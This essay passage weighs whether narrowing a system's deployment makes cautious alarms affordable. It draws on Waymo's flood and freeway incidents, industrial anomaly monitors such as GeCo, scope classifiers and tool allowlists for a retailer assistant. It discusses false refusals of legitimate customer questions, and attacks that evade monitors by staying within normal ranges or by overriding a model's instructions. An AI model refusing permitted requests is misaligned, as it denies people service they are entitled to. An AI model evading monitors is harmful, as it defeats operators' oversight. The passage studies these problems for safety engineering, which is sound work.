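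Another example came on November 18, 2026, when a storm flooded parts of San Francisco. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a Waymo that stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the only passable lanes. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several others got stuck on flooded streets and that Waymo paused its service. Driving on through deep water could have been worse, so an alarm was probably justified, but the blocking car still needed somewhere to go afterwards.

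## Whether a narrower deployment makes caution affordable

A company whose robotaxis stop too often can improve the alarm, choose a better fallback, or send the cars to fewer places. Sommer and Paxson similarly advised network researchers to keep a monitor's scope narrow. If an operator restricts the places, users, tasks or tools that an AI system deals with, fewer harmless cases should be unfamiliar, and the alarms may become few enough to act on. The operator would then have usable conservatism, meaning a policy that treats the unfamiliar as dangerous and catches real danger without too much disruption.

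### Three effects of narrowing

Narrowing a deployment can exclude some cases before they reach the system. For example, the retailer's assistant might accept only questions about existing orders. Narrowing can also make the remaining traffic more uniform, which makes it easier to learn what normal traffic looks like. And it can limit the possible harm, since an assistant with no access to addresses cannot reveal them.

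The earlier example had a million cases, 100 of them dangerous and 5% of them novel. The monitor raised 50 real alarms and about 54,500 false ones. Suppose an entry rule rejects 80% of the novel harmless cases and 40% of the dangerous ones. Suppose also that more uniform traffic lets the engineers cut the false alarm rate on familiar cases from 1% to 0.1% without losing recall.

| Change | Harmless cases turned away | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
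|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | about 54,500 | 0.09% |
| Entry rule | 40,000 | 30 | about 18,500 | 0.16% |
| More uniform traffic | 0 | 50 | about 46,000 | 0.11% |
| Both | 40,000 | 30 | about 9,950 | 0.30% |

With both changes, the operator needs about 62 reviewers a day instead of 340. Precision is still far below 1%, though, so each alarm is hardly more likely to be correct. The entry rule also turned away 40,000 harmless cases to stop 40 dangerous ones, so its precision as a safety trigger is only 0.1%. This is easy to overlook because nobody counts the harmless cases it turns away as false alarms.

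Limiting harm, by contrast, weakens the case for acting on alarms, because a response is worthwhile only when precision times the harm averted exceeds its cost. If a leak does $50 of damage instead of $5,000, a $2 review needs a precision of about 4% instead of 0.04% to pay for itself. The retailer might then stop reviewing alarms and still be better off than before.

### Operational design domains

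Makers of autonomous vehicles specify a vehicle's operating restrictions in an operational design domain. Hodge and colleagues explain that this domain combines a description of the environment with a description of the system, and that the vehicle's safety argument depends on both. The argument may not hold outside the domain, so the vehicle needs a way to detect that it has left.

Some departures from a system's permitted conditions are easy to detect. A car can compare its position with a map, check the time and measure its speed without a learned model of what is normal. Other conditions are much harder to check. For example, a rule against driving through deep water helps only if the car can distinguish a flooded street from a wet one.

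A car can also be unprepared for something inside its domain. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a rare European traffic sign that a detector may not learn, and contrast it with a Chinese sign, which is outside the European domain. They also describe a sign that was in the training images but that the network failed to learn because the engineers chose the settings that gave the best overall score. A domain check could at best detect the Chinese sign. A novelty monitor might also flag the rare European one. The sign that the network failed to learn may look familiar, so an error predictor would have a better chance of catching it. For a car meant to drive anywhere, the domain is the whole world, so a domain check has nothing to detect.

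Ordinary roads contain plenty of novelty, both harmful and harmless. *2COOOL* (AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of more than 200 dashcam videos of unusual road hazards, including kangaroos, wild boars, smoke and windblown plastic bags. A car that brakes hard for every unfamiliar object will avoid hitting some boars, but it will also brake for plastic bags and risk being hit from behind. Restricting the car to one city might eliminate the kangaroos, but the car would still encounter plastic bags.

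### California's freeway restriction

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo robotaxis entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. The order covers the company's permits for both deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

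A DMV spokesperson quoted in KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* said the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones where workers and equipment were present. The DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May. Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026) reports that federal regulators counted 13 such entries in Phoenix and San Francisco in April and May, and that Waymo recalled thousands of robotaxis in June to fix their software. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May and resumed them later in the year.

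After the November order, Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere, even outside California, where the DMV has no authority. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Waymo kept its robotaxis running on surface streets and continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. It said the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

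These hazards arose inside the approved domain. Freeways were on the list of permitted roads, and a crew can close part of any road overnight. Waymo also already knew about construction zones by November, because it had recalled its cars over them five months earlier. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the cars' software registered the closures as unfamiliar, so the incidents are not a test of a novelty monitor. They do show that a company can know about a hazard, try to fix the problem and still fail to keep its cars away from it.

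The DMV could have ordered Waymo to stay out of active construction zones. That rule would have targeted the danger closely, but a car can follow it only by recognising construction zones, which Waymo's cars had failed to do. A freeway ban is much cruder because it also rules out freeway miles where nobody is working. However, a car can follow it using only a map, and a regulator can check compliance from location records. Cars would still encounter construction zones on surface streets, but they usually drive more slowly there and have more places to pull over, so both mistakes and stops are likely to do less harm.

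Before it lets the cars back on freeways, the DMV wants proof that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The amount of evidence needed depends on what "reliably" means. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one encounter in 1,000 ends with a car entering a closed zone, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters with no entries. Waymo could simulate that many, but the simulations would have to resemble real closures, which vary in cones, signs, lighting and layout.

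### Industrial plants as the favourable case

A water-treatment plant should suit an anomaly monitor far better than a road does. The same pumps and valves do the same work every day, physics limits how readings can change, and no customers make unexpected requests. Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) note in *A False Sense of Security?* that industrial devices communicate in regular patterns that stay largely unchanged over time.

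Many researchers test their monitors on recordings from SWaT, a water-treatment plant built for research. According to *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026), the recordings track 51 variables and include seven days of normal operation and a test period of 449,920 seconds, or about 5.2 days, during which researchers attacked the plant.

One of the most successful monitors on this data is GeCo, which learns only from normal operation. It finds an equation that predicts each reading from the others. For example, the level in a tank depends on its previous level and on how much water flows in and out. GeCo then adds up the prediction errors over time, using a standard method called CUSUM:

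- running total = max(0, previous total + size of the error − allowance)

Suppose the error is normally about 0.5 mm and the allowance is 0.6 mm, so the total stays near zero. If an attacker then falsifies the level so that it appears to rise by an extra 1 mm every second, the error grows to about 1 mm and the total rises by 0.4 a second. The total reaches a threshold of 20 after 50 seconds, even though no single reading was far from its prediction.

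In its developers' tests, GeCo detected 31 of SWaT's 36 attacks and raised four false alarms, or fewer than one a day. Five other monitors raised between 14 and 182 false alarms, or roughly 3 to 35 a day. In two days on WADI, a connected water-distribution testbed, GeCo detected 11 of 14 attacks and raised no false alarms.

Some of the developers' choices helped keep these numbers low. They counted an unbroken alarm as one, however long it lasted, ignored alarms within a minute of an attack, and chose two of GeCo's settings separately for each plant. An operator might not find such good settings. In *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2024) found that monitors trained only on normal data can be hard to tune and can perform worse as a result. But with its default settings, GeCo also detected all five attacks on a simulated chemical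 process and raised no false alarms in 6.7 hours.

Even in this favourable setting, one false alarm a day would mean that most alarms in a real plant are false. If the plant is attacked once in ten years, it will have about 3,650 false alarms per attack, and a monitor that detects 86% of attacks will have a precision of about 0.02%. The plant could still afford to investigate every alarm because there are so few. At $200 per investigation, this is worth the money if detecting an attack prevents more than about $850,000 of damage. If every alarm instead triggered a $50,000 shutdown, detection would have to prevent more than about $210 million.

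### When the plant changes

That conclusion depends on the plant continuing to behave as it did in the reference set. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the saved outputs of five monitors, including GeCo. It used a form of Mahalanobis distance to measure how unusual each monitor's prediction errors were, and set the threshold at the level that 1% of normal training readings exceeded. The threshold flagged 78% to 80% of later normal readings from SWaT for four of the monitors, and 1.3% for GeCo.

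At 80%, the alarm would be on for about 19 of every 24 hours of normal operation, compared with about 19 minutes at 1.3%. These figures come from the researchers' own score, so the monitors' original alarm rules might do better or worse. Typical normal scores for one monitor, GDN, rose during the recording to about 10,000 times the expected level. The researchers did not identify the physical cause.

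An operator can try to keep up by resetting the threshold from recent scores, or by updating the reference set as well. Shi and colleagues tested both, using the preceding 12 hours of data with a one-hour delay. They paused updates to the reference set when there had been many recent alarms, to make an attack less likely to enter it. Each table cell gives recall, then the false alarm rate.

| Monitor | Original reference and threshold | New threshold only | New reference and threshold |
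|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 93% / 80% | 16% / 10% | 35% / 1.3% |
| FuSAGNet | 95% / 79% | 20% / 2.0% | 71% / 1.4% |
| TranAD | 93% / 78% | 1% / 2.2% | 7% / 2.1% |
| NSIBF | 94% / 80% | 71% / 3.3% | 40% / 4.7% |
| GeCo | 69% / 1.3% | 16% / 0.7% | 5% / 1.2% |

Updating greatly reduced false alarms for the four monitors whose references were out of date, but it also lowered recall, sometimes to almost zero. One attack lasted ten hours, long enough to fill most of a 12-hour window and start to look normal. Updating only made GeCo worse, because its original reference still fitted the plant.

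The best policy therefore depends on whether normal operation has changed. Shi and colleagues tested for this by checking whether typical scores had risen far above their expected level. Across five monitors and three testbeds, updating only when this check was positive gave an average AUROC of 0.809, compared with 0.751 for never updating and 0.759 for always updating. But the check used each complete recording, including hours an operator would not have seen yet. It also transferred poorly to a distillation process that runs in short batches, where only 5 of the 17 updates it triggered helped.

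Planned changes are easier to handle because somebody knows about them. *DAICS* (2020) relies on a technician to recognise when new hardware or software has caused a false alarm, and the monitor then adjusts part of its model. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends suspending alarms when the operating regime changes, retraining on the new normal, and scheduling retraining in advance where possible. Suspending alarms avoids many false ones, but it leaves the plant unmonitored when contractors and new software may be present. An operator could reduce that risk by keeping fixed safety limits in force during retraining.

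The seven days of normal operation recorded in SWaT include no change of season or annual overhaul, so the results don't measure how many false alarms either would cause. Water utilities have longer records, but *A Multivariate Statistical Framework for Detection, Classification and Pre-localization of Anomalies* (2025) warns that these may contain unrecorded leaks, changes in consumption and sensor faults. In its tests, learning from all the available data was in some ways better than first removing suspicious readings, and one removal method increased false alarms.

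A monitor can also raise false alarms after a change that has no effect on the water. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* describes a simulation in which researchers at RWTH Aachen University replaced wired connections with wireless ones. Radio disturbance increased the variation in message timing from less than 0.5 milliseconds to more than 1.4 milliseconds, enough to cause false alarms in monitors that rely on regular message timing. The same researchers tested a language-model-based detector on SWaT, and it raised alerts almost constantly, so an unsuitable detector can fail even in a narrow setting.

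### Attacks within the normal range

Kus and colleagues tested three detectors on traffic from a gas pipeline testbed with 35 types of attack in seven categories. Like guard models, the detectors were trained on labelled attacks as well as normal traffic. When the researchers left one category of malicious commands out of the training data, one detector's recall on that category fell from 97.8% to 2.2%. Even in a plant with highly regular traffic, these detectors had mostly learned to recognise particular attacks.

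This supports the case for monitors that learn only from normal data, but another result suggests that they may miss some attacks too. Three of the attacks reported random pressure values. Two reported impossible values, such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹, and the detectors caught these attacks even without training on them. The third reported values mostly within the normal range, such as 7.52, and all three detectors' recall on it dropped sharply when it was left out of training.

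A novelty monitor that checks only whether pressures are within their usual range would presumably miss that attack too. One that models how readings depend on each other, as GeCo does, has a better chance of catching it, because a false pressure reading may not fit the state of the pump and valve. But Kus and colleagues point out that an attacker can also push the process into an unsafe state by sending ordinary commands at chosen moments. To detect this, a monitor would have to model which sequences and timings are normal, and the more detail it models, the more harmless variation it will flag.

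### Assistants with a single purpose

A language-model assistant can cover a narrow subject even though its users can type anything. Developers of older digital assistants called a request out of scope if it matched none of the tasks the assistant supported. CLINC150, a 2019 test collection, contains 150 kinds of supported request and a separate set of out-of-scope requests. In the original tests, classifiers sorted supported requests well but struggled to recognise out-of-scope ones.

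A developer today could train a classifier on examples of permitted and unrelated requests, then use it to screen out off-topic requests before they reach the assistant. If the classifier handles Welsh, it would pass a Welsh question about a sofa because the question is about furniture, whereas a novelty monitor might flag it as unusual. Classification is also easier when the permitted subject is narrow, as it was with Shah's apple leaves. Questions about furniture orders vary more than leaves do, so a text classifier may not do as well as Shah's detector.

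Being off topic is not the same as being dangerous, though. Suppose the retailer receives 20,000 harmless conversations in a month, 600 of them off topic, and 20 dangerous ones, five of them off topic. A classifier turns away 95% of off-topic conversations and, by mistake, 1% of those about furniture:

- off-topic harmless conversations turned away: 570
- harmless questions about furniture turned away: 194
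- dangerous conversations turned away: about 5
- dangerous conversations that pass: about 15

About three quarters of the requests the classifier rejects are off topic, but only about 0.6% are dangerous. It also misses most of the dangerous requests, because a person who wants another customer's address can ask for it in a question about an order. The retailer may still find the classifier worthwhile, since a polite reply that the assistant deals only with furniture causes little inconvenience and accuses nobody.

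The 194 false refusals matter more because those customers asked questions the assistant was meant to answer. These refusals are also unlikely to be spread evenly across questions. A customer who asks whether a varnish is safe for a baby's cot is asking about furniture, but the question resembles a medical one. Anthropic's harm classifiers showed a similar pattern, with far more false alarms on very hard science questions than on ordinary chemistry questions. A developer who tests a scope classifier only on obvious cases, such as questions about sofas and requests for poems, will therefore underestimate its false refusals. The test should also include unusual questions that the assistant should answer and related ones that it should refuse.

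Another approach is to train the assistant itself to decline everything outside its purpose. The model can then use the whole conversation to judge what a customer means, and the operator doesn't need a second program. But the operator has no separate score to adjust, and because a refusal looks like any other reply, somebody has to read samples of the conversations to find out how often the assistant declines a proper request. An attacker who can get the model to ignore its other instructions may also be able to get it to answer requests outside its purpose.

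### Lists of permitted actions

An operator can restrict what an assistant does more reliably than what people say to it. An allowlist is a list of permitted actions, and the software around the model blocks everything else. A retailer's list might let the assistant look up an order, change a delivery date, start a return and hand the customer over to staff.

Reiter's closed-world assumption is sound here because the retailer decides which actions its assistant may take, just as the airline decides which flights it runs. An action missing from the list is therefore not allowed.

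The list can also restrict the details of an action. If the assistant can look up only the logged-in customer's orders, it cannot retrieve another customer's address, whether the request is in plain English or hidden in encoded text. The retailer can therefore prevent this leak without detecting the attempt. Blocked attempts are still worth logging, and each entry records the forbidden action, which makes it much easier to investigate than a high novelty score.

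Allowlists cause false refusals too. A customer may have a good reason to ask about a gift that a relative ordered from another account. If 2% of the 20,000 harmless conversations need an action that is not on the list, staff have to handle 400 of them. At $2 each, this costs $800 a month, much less than the $5,000 harm from one leaked address. For an assistant that writes software or does research, a much larger share of harmless work would fall outside any short list, and an allowlist could make the assistant nearly useless.

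A list of permitted actions also cannot rule out harmful combinations of them. Even five tools allow about 9.8 million sequences of ten calls. Someone with a stolen customer password could look up an order, change its delivery date and start a false return, using only permitted actions. A monitor could look for unusual sequences, and it would have far fewer to learn than with 30 tools, but most of this fraud would probably resemble what real customers do.

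Rules written by experts can detect fewer attacks than learned ones. GeCo's developers collected 63 rules that experts had written for SWaT, for example that a meter should register flow when the valve before it is open. They removed 16 because of frequent false alarms and 14 as duplicates. The remaining 33 detected 19 of the 36 attacks with three false alarms, while GeCo's learned rules detected 31 with four false alarms. The experts' original set would probably have raised more false alarms, because it included the 16 rules removed for that reason.

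Those rules describe how a plant behaves, and they can be wrong. A rule about which database an assistant may open is a decision that the software enforces. Allowlists should therefore work better where operators control the possible actions than where they try to describe how customers, traffic or water will behave.

### What narrowing costs

The operator gives up every harmless use that falls outside the boundary. Waymo's pause removed freeway trips in five markets, including those that wouldn't have passed any construction. A restriction can also create other risks. A passenger who can't take a robotaxi on the freeway may drive instead, and a longer route on surface streets has more junctions and pedestrians. A fair assessment of a restriction has to account for what people will do instead.

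Narrow systems also have less data to learn from. Suppose a company replaces one general assistant with 25 specialised ones and divides 50,000 reference conversations equally among them, so that each gets 2,000. If the engineers set aside 400 of these to calibrate the threshold, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/401, so the operator cannot usefully set a false alarm rate below about 0.25%. The traffic has to become much more uniform to make up for the smaller sample.

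The boundary may not last, because customers ask for what it excludes and competitors may offer it. Waymo resumed freeway service after the pause in May, and by November its cars were entering construction zones again. An operator who widens a domain needs new reference cases, a new threshold and a new estimate of the false alarm rate, because the old ones cover only part of the current traffic. Advani's classifier for false success, for example, needed labelled examples from the new area when it moved between airline and retail tasks.

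If a narrowly deployed system raises few alarms over a long period, its operator may conclude that the system is safe and widen the deployment, when the restriction was preventing harm. The small number of alarms is little evidence of the monitor's recall on dangers that the restriction excluded.

### Conditions for usable conservatism

Narrowing has worked best where most of these conditions held:

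1. **The operator controls what is normal.** A plant's engineers decide which pumps run, and a retailer decides which tools its assistant can use. Neither a robotaxi company nor the retailer controls what the public will do.
2. **The system can check the boundary directly.** A map can settle whether a road is a freeway, and software can compare a tool call with a list. A rule about construction zones or harmful intentions depends on the same kind of recognition that may be failing.
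3. **The reference set still fits.** GeCo's false alarm rate stayed close to its target on SWaT, while the same threshold had the other four monitors in alarm for most of the day. An operator has to keep checking this on fresh harmless cases, and staff have to report planned changes before they happen.
4. **Alarms are few in absolute terms.** One a day at a plant, like Google's ten investigations a day, is affordable even if nearly all are false. A system that handles a million cases a day needs a far lower false alarm rate to reach the same number.
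5. **The response is cheap and safe.** Investigating an alarm or redirecting a customer meets this condition. Shutting down a plant or stopping in a freeway lane usually doesn't, and the domain may have to shrink further until a safe stop is possible.
6. **Something else covers familiar-looking danger.** Limits on access and physical safety limits still work when an attacker's commands look ordinary, and a novelty monitor does not.

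The evidence for these conditions is uneven. The plant results come from testbeds and from recordings a few days long, and the retailer figures are worked examples. A stronger test would run one monitor for a year on both a general assistant and a restricted version of it, with the same base model and the same reviewers. Researchers would count real alarms, false alarms, missed dangers and harmless requests refused as out of scope. If they didn't count those refusals, the restricted version would almost certainly look better than it was.
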